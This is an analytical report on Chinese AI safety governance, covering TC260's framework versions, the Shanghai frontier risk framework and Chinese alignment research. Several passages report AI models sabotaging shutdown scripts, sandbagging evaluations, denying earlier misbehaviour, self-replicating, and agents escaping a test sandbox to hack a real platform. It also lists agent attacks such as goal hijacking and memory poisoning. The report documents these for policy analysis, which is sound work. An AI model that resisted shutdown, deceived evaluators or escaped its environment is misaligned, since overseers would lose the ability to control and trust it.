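If an electricity company lets an AI agent reroute power across a province without asking anyone, the risk belongs near the top of the scale, because the agent acts on its own in critical infrastructure that millions of people depend on. If the same company uses the same model to summarise meetings for ten managers, the risk is low. Grading risk this way is sensible because most harm from AI depends on what people use it for.

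The method is less suited to a model that is dangerous before anybody outside the company has used it. Imagine that a developer sets its strongest unreleased model to work on designing the next one, with 30 engineers watching. The level of intelligence is as high as it gets, but the scale is tiny, and no sector regulator is responsible for a laboratory's internal research. A Western frontier safety framework would start from what the model can do. (So does the framework of the Shanghai laboratory where Wang works.)

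Sheehan and Singer found the grading system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt the system. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading.

### Self-improvement and agents in version 3.0

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed human foresight and control "requires attention and vigilance".

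The Chinese phrase 自我递归提升 is nearly a literal translation of "recursive self-improvement". The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it later became central to alignment research. TC260 had already mentioned algorithmic "self-improvement" in a 2019 white paper, so it did not need a recent foreign source. By 2026, TC260 had put the idea in the preface and treated it as something that had begun. In the preface, TC260 calls for vigilance but sets no limit on using AI to develop AI.

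The opening section on principles calls on people to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but it doesn't commit anyone to adopting them. A smaller change in the same section, to the order in which risks are listed, may matter as much. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and people's rights, in that order. Version 3.0 lists people's rights first, followed by the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The general statement of aims no longer includes a pledge to safeguard national sovereignty. The order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, but Chinese drafters pay attention to it.

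Much of the present wording of the principle on loss of control has an obvious domestic source. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to guard against abuse and malicious use, in the translation that MIRI quotes. TC260 lists the same four things in the same order, followed by the same references to the line of security, abuse and malicious use. The principle itself dates from 2025, so the speech cannot explain why it exists. No public record establishes where Xi's speechwriters found their ideas.

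Most of the new material concerns AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. TC260 had made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026. Its earlier report on agent threats dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. However, AI Safety in China saw some concern about loss of control in the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and allow people to intervene.

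Version 3.0 gives agents a nine-page appendix and divides their risks into four kinds:

- **Identity and permissions:** an attacker steals an agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than it needs.
- **Planning:** the agent misunderstands what the user wants, drifts from the task, or follows a goal that an attacker has substituted.
- **Tools:** a program or service that the agent relies on feeds it false data.
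- **Memory:** the agent keeps things it should not, or somebody plants false memories in it.

These are computer security concerns. OWASP, an international non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released a list for AI agents in December 2025 that included goal hijacking, misuse of tools, "identity and privilege abuse" and memory poisoning. The first heading in the Chinese list, 身份和权限滥用风险, means "risk of identity and permission abuse". The similarity makes OWASP a plausible source, but these terms are so common among security engineers that TC260 could have taken them from elsewhere.

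In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law explained why the framework covers AI agent risks. He said people used to project information from the physical world into cyberspace, but agents acting in cyberspace now affect the physical world. TC260 lists robot risks separately, including injuries, emotional dependence and accidents that spread through a group of machines.

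### The box on unexpected behaviour

TC260 lists unexpected model behaviour among the inherent risks. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain access and resources without permission, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box then describes three kinds of incident, which TC260 attributes to "relevant industry reports" without naming any model, company or study. The cases below match these descriptions, but TC260 does not cite them.

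In the first, a model is told to shut down but continues its task by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, published almost exactly this result in 2025. Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems, warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for another, and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, for instance by overwriting the script. A script is an unusual detail in a general document on AI risk, so Palisade's experiment is very probably the origin. Chinese media covered the results, so the drafters could have learned of them without reading Palisade's own account.

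The second incident involves a model that realises it is being tested and deliberately does worse, which researchers call "sandbagging", or conceals what it has done, to get a more favourable evaluation. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, gave models an arithmetic test and documents saying that a high score would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99% to 34%. In other Apollo tests, OpenAI's o1 usually denied its earlier misbehaviour when researchers questioned it. These results fit both parts of the Chinese description, but several other studies reported similar behaviour, so the match with Apollo's work in particular is only moderate.

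The third is a model that breaks out of its test environment to raise its score and then hacks into a real system outside. This closely matches what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. A UN scientific panel described the same incident in similar terms, including broken isolation and deceived evaluators. Its brief came out on 21 September, according to the Chinese portal Sina, a week too late for TC260 to have used it.

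TC260 may also have had a Chinese case in mind. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) connects the framework's warning about self-acceleration with recent escapes by AI agents, and covers a sandbox breach involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. The reference to breaking into real systems for a test score still fits the OpenAI incident best.

The 2021 ethical norms rested on the assumption that a system would stop when told to. In the 2026 box, TC260 writes that such behaviour raises new problems for control, for the validity of safety tests and for "interruptibility" (可中断性). That term also has a history in alignment research. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford wrote a paper, "Safely Interruptible Agents", on how to train a system so that it does not learn to avoid interruption.

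The explanation of the danger has also improved. The model in the box resists shutdown because it is trying to finish its task, and it needs no self-awareness or desire to rule to do so. Many alignment researchers would explain Palisade's result the same way. When models fail to internalise safety rules, TC260 also blames insufficient "safety alignment" in training. It uses "alignment" here in the technical sense, to refer to the trained system.

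By 2026, TC260 had very probably borrowed from alignment research, at least from its experimental findings. The drafters may have learned of those findings from news reports without ever reading a technical paper. There is less evidence that they borrowed solutions. The "one-click control" of version 2.0 would have worked badly in Palisade's experiment, because the model could reach the switch. An engineer who took the box seriously would put the switch where the model could not reach it.

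A second box deals with agents that carry out cyberattacks without being asked to. TC260 writes that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and escaped test environments. This description is too general to trace to one experiment.

### Supply chains and closed models

Other risks in the framework come from China's own position. In version 1.0, TC260 listed the danger that "certain countries" would use export restrictions and other coercive measures to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. It plainly meant the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In version 3.0, TC260 calls the danger "prominent" and adds services to the supplies at risk, perhaps because American developers have restricted Chinese companies' access to their models. Neither the US nor the EU framework discussed below treats a foreign government's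 export controls as an AI safety risk.

A hospital that loses access to its AI supplier overnight has a safety problem, so this item is more than diplomacy. It is harder to see why the item belongs in the same class as biased algorithms, since the technology has no flaw in this case.

TC260 also criticises closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. It says that the vendor alone designs the safeguards, that the rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust, and that the safeguards often misjudge context. It lists fewer faults in open models, saying that anybody can remove or weaken their safeguards and that the developer cannot update every copy.

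The criticism suits Chinese industry, because many of its best models are open and most of the leading American ones are closed. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them for defence. This is a real advantage, but the drafters did not say whether open or closed models have the worse faults. For catastrophic misuse, open models fairly clearly do, because a company can still patch or withdraw a closed model.

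The drafters have given some attention to the risks of open models. According to a state television interview with Wen, reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), version 3.0 prohibits certain conduct when people download and use these models. The presenter called the prohibitions "red lines", but the framework is voluntary, so nobody is required to observe them.

### The content standard

A company can launch a chatbot in China without following the framework, but it can hardly get through the CAC's filing process without meeting the national standard on generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025. That standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. Under the 2024 document, a provider had to do the following:

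1. Sample each source of training data, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample was illegal or harmful.
2. Put at least 1,000 questions from its test bank to the model. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable.
3. Test the model on questions it should refuse. It had to refuse at least 95% of them.
4. Test it on questions it should answer, and refuse no more than 5%. These had to include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot could not pass by avoiding politics altogether.

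Eight of the 31 risks in the test bank concern core socialist values. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Colville, at China Media Project, bases his case on the first eight. He found that the sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat some academic research and public art as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism", and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible security risk.

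His more fundamental objection is that some Western safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information among the catastrophic risks, so a Chinese developer could make its model safer by the official standard and more dangerous by those researchers' standard. If he is right, the two sides disagree about what safety is, and listing more shared risks will not resolve that disagreement.

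Sheehan and Singer accept much of this. They write that control of political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and is likely to remain so. They reply, in effect, that other concerns have joined it and are not just meant to impress foreigners. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly met a week later. Within four months of version 1.0, it had also drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry out the framework, which officials would not have needed if they only wanted to impress other governments.

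The texts favour their reading of the framework. Version 1.0 lists 26 risks, and only a few concern political content. Even in the 2024 technical document, the same committee asked providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, so it was plainly thinking about both kinds of *anquan*.

Colville's argument is the stronger one on enforcement. Labelling of AI-generated content was among the first parts of the framework to become binding. A chatbot can fail a required test today for saying the wrong thing about Taiwan, but one that would sabotage its own shutdown would probably pass. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines on emergency response for AI, which would be a natural place for rules on systems that escape control, but according to AI Safety in China they mention frontier risks only briefly. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk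 AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that the leadership had not made up its mind.

### Legal force and the Western counterparts

The framework is voluntary and ranks below even a recommended standard, but Wen described version 3.0 as a "yardstick" that regulators can use to judge a company. The nearest American document, the AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary too. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

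| | TC260 framework | NIST framework | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Developers, providers, users and officials | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Method | Lists risks, pairs them with countermeasures and grades them | Four tasks for the organisation: govern, map, measure and manage | Each developer sets risk levels, tests its models and applies safeguards |
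| Loss of control | A governing principle, with examples of behaviour in 3.0 | No separate category | One of four risks that every signatory must assess |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, but offers a way to comply with the binding AI Act |

NIST mostly tells organisations how to find their own risks, while TC260 lists the risks for them. NIST's supplement on generative AI, published in July 2024, is a closer match to TC260's list. It lists 12 risks, including weapons, invented facts, bias and environmental damage, but not loss of control. NIST's main framework says that people should be able to shut down a system that departs from its expected behaviour, but it does not cover a system that resists being shut down.

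On this subject the Chinese framework is closer to the EU code. The other three risks in the code are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the code tells developers to take into account that models may deceive their evaluators. It appeared in July 2025, before versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the Chinese framework, and could have influenced both. Google DeepMind's framework is another possible source, but only for version 3.0. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a revision a week after version 2.0 that extended the company's framework to models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down.

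The practical difference is in what a developer must do after a bad test result. Suppose a new model disables a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. A signatory of the EU code should already have decided what level of risk it will accept, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sketches how a company could write this down. The signatory must compare the result with that level, strengthen its safeguards if necessary and report its assessment to the EU's AI Office. A Chinese developer can recognise the behaviour from TC260's box, but the box does not specify how many failures are too many or require the developer to report them.

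央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a system that combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical support centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' guardrails and urgently needed it.

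## The Shanghai frontier risk framework and exchanges between scientists

TC260 catalogues dangerous behaviour but sets no point at which a developer must stop. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, had already tried to set such points with Concordia AI, Brian Tse's safety organisation in Beijing. They published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the first version as an example for developers to adopt, so following it is voluntary.

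In November 2026 Concordia AI and the start-up Zhipu added a companion framework for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the danger lines of version 2.0 but changes the safeguards, because a developer cannot take back a model it has released.

### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

A red line marks an outcome developers should never accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. One of the biological red lines in the 2025 version was "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

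Developers work through six stages: they identify the risks, set thresholds, analyse the model, place it in a zone, reduce the risk and organise oversight. To judge how close a model is to a line, Tse and colleagues consider four things:

- **Deployment environment:** where people use the model, and what oversight there is.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm, from a criminal to a misaligned model.
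- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without its safeguards.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

The 2025 version used only the first three. In the companion, a model crosses a threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment", which places the model in one of three zones.

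| Zone | Model that stays on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment and continued monitoring | Full release, if modified versions would also be acceptably safe |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards, such as identity checks on users, content filters and limits on where people use the model | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or an online service while the developer decides about the weights |
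| Red | Suspend development or deployment | Suspend or postpone release and reassess |

Suppose a model could help a biology graduate correct mistakes in growing a dangerous virus, but normally refuses to. If the company that built it sells access online, the company can check who its customers are, block suspicious requests and close accounts, so a yellow-zone risk may be manageable. Publishing the weights leaves only the model's training to refuse, which an attacker can undo by retraining the model on a small number of harmful examples. The same model might therefore be fit to sell as a service but not to release. Because the refusals can be removed, the developer should remove them from its own copy, test what the model can then do, and treat the result as the model's real ability.

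The method is weakest in its treatment of societal resilience. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the "receiving society", but an open-weight model has no single receiving society. It reaches countries that screen orders for synthetic DNA on the same day as countries that do not, so the threshold ought to be based on the resilience of the less prepared countries.

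They also leave loss of control out of the companion, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that flaws in a popular open model, including an ability to game monitoring, spread to everything built on it, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

### Side by side with Anthropic's policy

The laboratory's own researchers provide the clearest evidence that it borrowed from a Western framework. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) introduced the yellow line seven months before the laboratory's framework came out, and said it was meant to "complement and extend" existing frameworks such as Anthropic's scaling policy. (The "law" is that safety should advance as fast as capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.) Few other Chinese documents both name the Western model for an idea and explain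 how they use it.

The table compares the Shanghai framework with Anthropic's policy as it stood in late 2025, before the company removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Anthropic's thresholds.

| Step | Shanghai framework | Anthropic's policy, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks | Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research |
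| Set the levels | A yellow and a red line | Two capability thresholds in each area |
| Test | Before development, before release and afterwards | After a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning |
| Respond to the lower level | Stronger safeguards, controlled deployment | A stronger set of safeguards |
| Respond to the higher level | Suspend development or deployment | A still stronger set of safeguards |
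| Decide | The developer's risk committees and review boards | The chief executive and a designated officer |

Under both the Shanghai framework and Anthropic's policy, a dangerous ability leads to stronger safeguards before the worst case occurs. They differ more at the higher level, where the Shanghai framework calls for suspension and Anthropic's policy called for better protection. This difference is smaller than it looks, because a developer using the Shanghai framework can still reduce the risk and try again. The Shanghai framework also covers persuasion, which had no threshold of its own in Anthropic's policy.

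Anthropic's thresholds were mainly qualitative, while xAI had set numerical ones. xAI's models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Numerical thresholds are easier for outsiders to check, but xAI's limit on dishonesty would still allow a model to lie 49% of the time on the test.

The laboratory also borrowed its tests, including WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions written in the United States. The six stages, however, probably share a source with the EU's code of practice, which follows a similar sequence. International standards on risk management already divide the work into identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, and Tse and colleagues cite one of those standards.

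At least eight of the companion's first 60 references are to Chinese companies, institutes or government bodies, including DeepSeek and TC260. Most of the others are to Western researchers and companies or to international reports. Stephen Casper, an American AI safety researcher, co-wrote six of the 60 cited works and commented on the draft. He had also run a workshop on open-weight risks with Concordia AI in Paris earlier in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Casper's cited work and comments are clear evidence that Western technical safety research reached a Chinese framework.

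Zhipu's part in the companion gives advice to developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to anything on any particular model, so it does not amount to the safety framework the company promised at Seoul. Zhipu has, however, tried something like the yellow-zone procedure. In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, it let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before widening access, and it released the full weights only after safety evaluations. Zhipu helped write that account, but anyone could see the order of the release, and holding back weights puts a company that competes on openness at a disadvantage.

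### What the laboratory found

The laboratory published test results along with the 2025 framework. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, examined leading models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. As of July 2025:

- no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research;
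- most models were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone;
- most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion;
- for biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone;
- no model crossed a red line in any area.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also acknowledges limits in its methods that may have affected the results. Its biology finding, which covered many companies' models, was similarly uncertain to one Anthropic reached in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's lower threshold for weapons, so it applied stronger safeguards to the model. The companies whose models the Shanghai researchers assessed had never agreed to act on the researchers' finding.

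In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the combined area of biology and chemistry. It used harder scenarios, such as testing whether a model could copy itself when computing resources were short.

The 2025 results are now out of date. Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform, and its *AI Safety in China* summarized the May 2026 results as showing that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform and the laboratory use different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the green result for cyberattacks is not a reliable description of today's models.

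The same laboratory also worked on political content. It is listed as a drafter in the preface to TC260's 2024 document on generative AI, so it has helped write rules covering both senses of *anquan*.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on short public statements. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, is one of the main conveners. Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's expert committee, signed two of the first three statements, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

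| Meeting | Main message |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Countries must coordinate research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks from uncontrolled AI development |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good, and states should prepare together for emergencies |
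| Shanghai, July 2025 | Governments need red lines, and researchers should work on systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing statement is a likely source for the Shanghai framework. Four of its five red lines closely match areas that the laboratory tested 16 months later, and the fifth, power-seeking, is the hardest to test. Two of the four, self-replication and deception, come from alignment research and were missing from China's ethics principles. The shared term "red line" is weaker evidence, because Chinese officials had long used it for limits such as the minimum area of farmland.

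If the laboratory did draw on the statement, "Western influence" is only partly accurate. Many of the ideas on the statement's list began in Western research, but Chinese scientists had already helped to write and sign the statement in China.

The meetings also gave foreign scientists some access to officials. Concordia AI reported that Geoffrey Hinton privately discussed AI safety with Chinese government officials during the Shanghai conference in July 2025. It is unknown what the officials concluded from these talks.

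### Concordia AI as a go-between

Concordia AI conveys ideas between China and other countries. It published a report in Chinese on releasing models responsibly in April 2024, and its English newsletter and annual *State of AI Safety in China* explain Chinese policy to foreigners. The latest edition of the annual report came out in July 2026. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, Concordia AI held a forum where Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory, and Xue Lan appeared with Yoshua Bengio.

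Its staff also write for international projects. Kwan Yee Ng was on the writing team of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads. Duan Yawen co-wrote an index of the safety features of AI agents, and Tse co-wrote the Oxford-led *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

This makes Concordia AI a valuable source but not a neutral one. It wants China to take catastrophic risks seriously, and it also supplies much of the English-language evidence on whether China does. Its newsletter is usually careful. For instance, it reported that CAICT's published safety results had narrowed in 2025 to hallucinations and coding models. Still, a reader who relied on it alone could easily overestimate how much of Chinese AI policy concerns frontier risks, because the newsletter focuses on them.

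### How China got a counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Several leading Chinese experts soon wanted one for China too. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute raised the subject. At a meeting in July, the Party's Central Committee set the goal of an AI safety supervision system but did not specify which risks it meant.

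Rival groups then competed for the role. Institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations naming another national network. This competition led to the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025.

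It was a coalition rather than a new agency, and its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and an industrial development institute under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues credit Yao, Xue, Zeng and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying with much of the work of building it. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted the launch in Paris during an international AI summit.

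CnAISDA represents China in discussions with other countries' institutes and advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Singer and colleagues think the coalition let the government avoid choosing among the rivals. China took the idea of a safety institute from Britain and America but built its own as a network, as the other latecomers Canada, France and India had done. It kept the British focus on catastrophic risks, which France and India had played down.

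Its later work fits that description. In July 2025 it added its name to the companies' revised safety pledge. According to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), it organised a closed-door meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure a year later, covering evaluation, standards and cooperation. The co-hosts included the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, part of the state group that publishes China's message in foreign languages.

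### Chinese alignment research

Chinese scientists also do their own alignment research. In October 2023 Jiaming Ji and colleagues, in a team led from Peking University, published "AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey". They set four goals for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They divided the work into "forward alignment", which means training a system to have these properties, and "backward alignment", which means checking that it has them and governing its use. Researchers use what they learn from checking in the next round of training.

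The survey, which Tse, Ng and Duan of Concordia AI helped write, mostly organises research done elsewhere, but it is the clearest sign that by 2023 a large Chinese group understood the field in detail. It treats "controllability" as a property that researchers must build into a system and test, whereas the 2021 ethical norms simply required it.

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open models could make working copies of themselves on a computer. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 90%. The researchers treated this as crossing a red line, which was too strong a conclusion because the models had been told to copy themselves and already had access to their weights. A model on a company's servers would first have to get past the company's security.

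Another Peking University paper, "Language Models Resist Alignment", won a best-paper award at a leading computational linguistics conference in 2025. Ji and colleagues found that a model trained to behave well tends to revert towards its original behaviour when trained further. The tendency was stronger in larger models and those trained on more data. The finding addresses the central problem of alignment and helps explain why the safeguards of open-weight models are so easy to remove.

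The Shanghai laboratory produced SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate frontier risk benchmark from Zeng's group. Enmeng Lu, who had helped draft the Beijing AI Principles seven years earlier, is a co-author. Companies have begun to publish too. An October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking by agents.

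Tse wrote in *Time* in August 2025 that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. Such counts depend heavily on which papers are included, and they don't measure quality, but they are good evidence that Chinese alignment research involves more than a few people who attend foreign conferences.

### Ideas that travelled west

The description of AI safety as a "global public good" is the best candidate for a Chinese idea in an international text. Xue was the lead drafter of a paper on this theme that several Chinese institutions released in July 2024, and the same phrase appeared two months later in the Venice statement of the International Dialogues. The timing and the overlap in people make a Chinese contribution fairly likely, although Western scientists could have known the phrase without Xue. Economists had used it for decades about things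 like disease control, and Chinese leaders had applied it to vaccines.

Chinese experts also help shape what the field regards as its consensus. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out priorities for AI safety research and lists a steering committee of 14, five of whom work at Chinese institutions: Tse, Xue, Yao, Zhou and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Chinese initiatives have also gained recognition, though that is weaker than influence. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026 highlighted TC260's framework and the pledge by 17 Chinese companies.

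According to Zhou's web page at Tsinghua, international AI safety institutions have "adopted" the 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues, but the page does not name the institutions. The work on open weights is more likely to be used abroad, because most Western frameworks assume that developers can monitor and withdraw their models, and Chinese developers have had more reason to work out what to do when this is impossible.

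### Is it mostly for foreign audiences?

Sceptics believe that Chinese talk of frontier safety mainly repeats Western concepts to win China a place in international discussions. CnAISDA supports their case. China launched it abroad, its main job is to talk to foreigners, and Singer and colleagues themselves think government support for it probably comes mostly from a wish to join global discussions. The Shanghai laboratory's evaluations were in English and in a format that Western researchers would recognise. AI Frontiers praised them for building on global best practices, which a sceptic could call imitation.

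In July 2026 Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss of control of AI, but a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thought it still unclear whether China's leaders were worried about alignment in the sense that safety researchers use. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that in September, after warnings from Silicon Valley about human extinction, China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering". She thought Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart.

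However, much of the evidence on the other side is domestic, and foreign governments would hardly notice most of it. After the Party's 2024 decision, a senior official from Jiangsu province called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology". Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want a future AI law to require developers to guard against catastrophes from loss of control. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the safety benchmark it uses to test Chinese products.

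The scientists have also given stronger warnings than advisers would if they wanted only to please foreigners and their own government. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and said "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing.

The sceptics are therefore probably wrong about the scientists but partly right about the state. The government has let the scientists speak and given them titles, but it has used little of its power to advance their proposals. For example, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of its new benchmark, and it is unclear when CAICT will publish results on the frontier risks.

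### From the circle to official texts

A few people take part in the international exchanges and also work on Chinese official texts.

| Person | Work with foreign scientists | Official role in China |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou Bowen | Singapore Consensus steering committee | Member of the 2019 expert committee; chairs TC260's AI safety working group |
| Xue Lan | International Dialogues; 2024 *Science* paper on extreme AI risks | Chairs the expert committee; advises the State Council |
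| Zeng Yi | International AI Safety Report 2025; statement on extinction risk | A main drafter of the 2019 principles |
| Gao Qiqi | 2024 *Science* paper | Member of the 2019 expert committee |
| Andrew Yao | Convener of the International Dialogues | None known as a drafter, but Xi has written him a public letter of praise |

Singer and colleagues date the first significant appearance of concern about catastrophic risks in policy to the 2021 ethical norms, citing the clause on human control. This reads too much into the clause, which appears alongside rights closer to consumer protection. The norms also dropped the 2019 promise to study more advanced AI.

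Zhou's position matters more today because he chairs the working group that TC260 set up in March 2026 to draft AI safety standards. At its first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". His vice-chairs come from the emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry, a state body that evaluates information security, and CAICT, so the group will probably give a lot of weight to political and cyber security. TC260's priorities for the year include agents, guardrails and the grading of applications, but not dangerous capabilities.

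Zhou's colleague Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory that tests models for self-replication, has a smaller role explaining policy to the public. His commentary on version 2.0 of TC260's framework appeared on the Cyberspace Administration's website, and China Daily reports that he described the framework's aims as protecting national security, social stability and long-term survival.

Advice also reaches the top leadership directly. The scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned that July that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. A year later Xi distinguished between "inherent" (内生) and "derivative" (衍生) risks. TC260's 2025 framework uses the same terms for two of its three classes of risk, so its vocabulary had probably reached his speechwriters.

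The thresholds have spread less widely than the vocabulary. Version 3.0, which TC260 released in September 2026, has no red lines, although by then the Shanghai framework had been public for 14 months and Zhou had chaired the working group for six months.

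## Chinese AI diplomacy and the 2026 calls to slow development

TC260 and the Shanghai laboratory write mainly for people who build or regulate AI. China's leaders and foreign ministry address other governments, and their AI texts mostly concern who may develop the technology and who sets the rules. This agenda conflicted with a Western safety argument in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown and the ministry responded with an accusation of fearmongering. Two months later, the Party's main theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival.

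### Texts for foreign readers

China's foreign ministry published a position paper on the ethical governance of AI in November 2022. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, the country's overseas infrastructure programme. A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and an action plan on AI ethics at the same event a year later.

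| Text | What it asks for | On dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper, 2022 | Ethics rules and self-discipline by researchers; an international agreement on AI ethics with wide participation | Avoid immature technology that could do serious harm; keep AI under human control |
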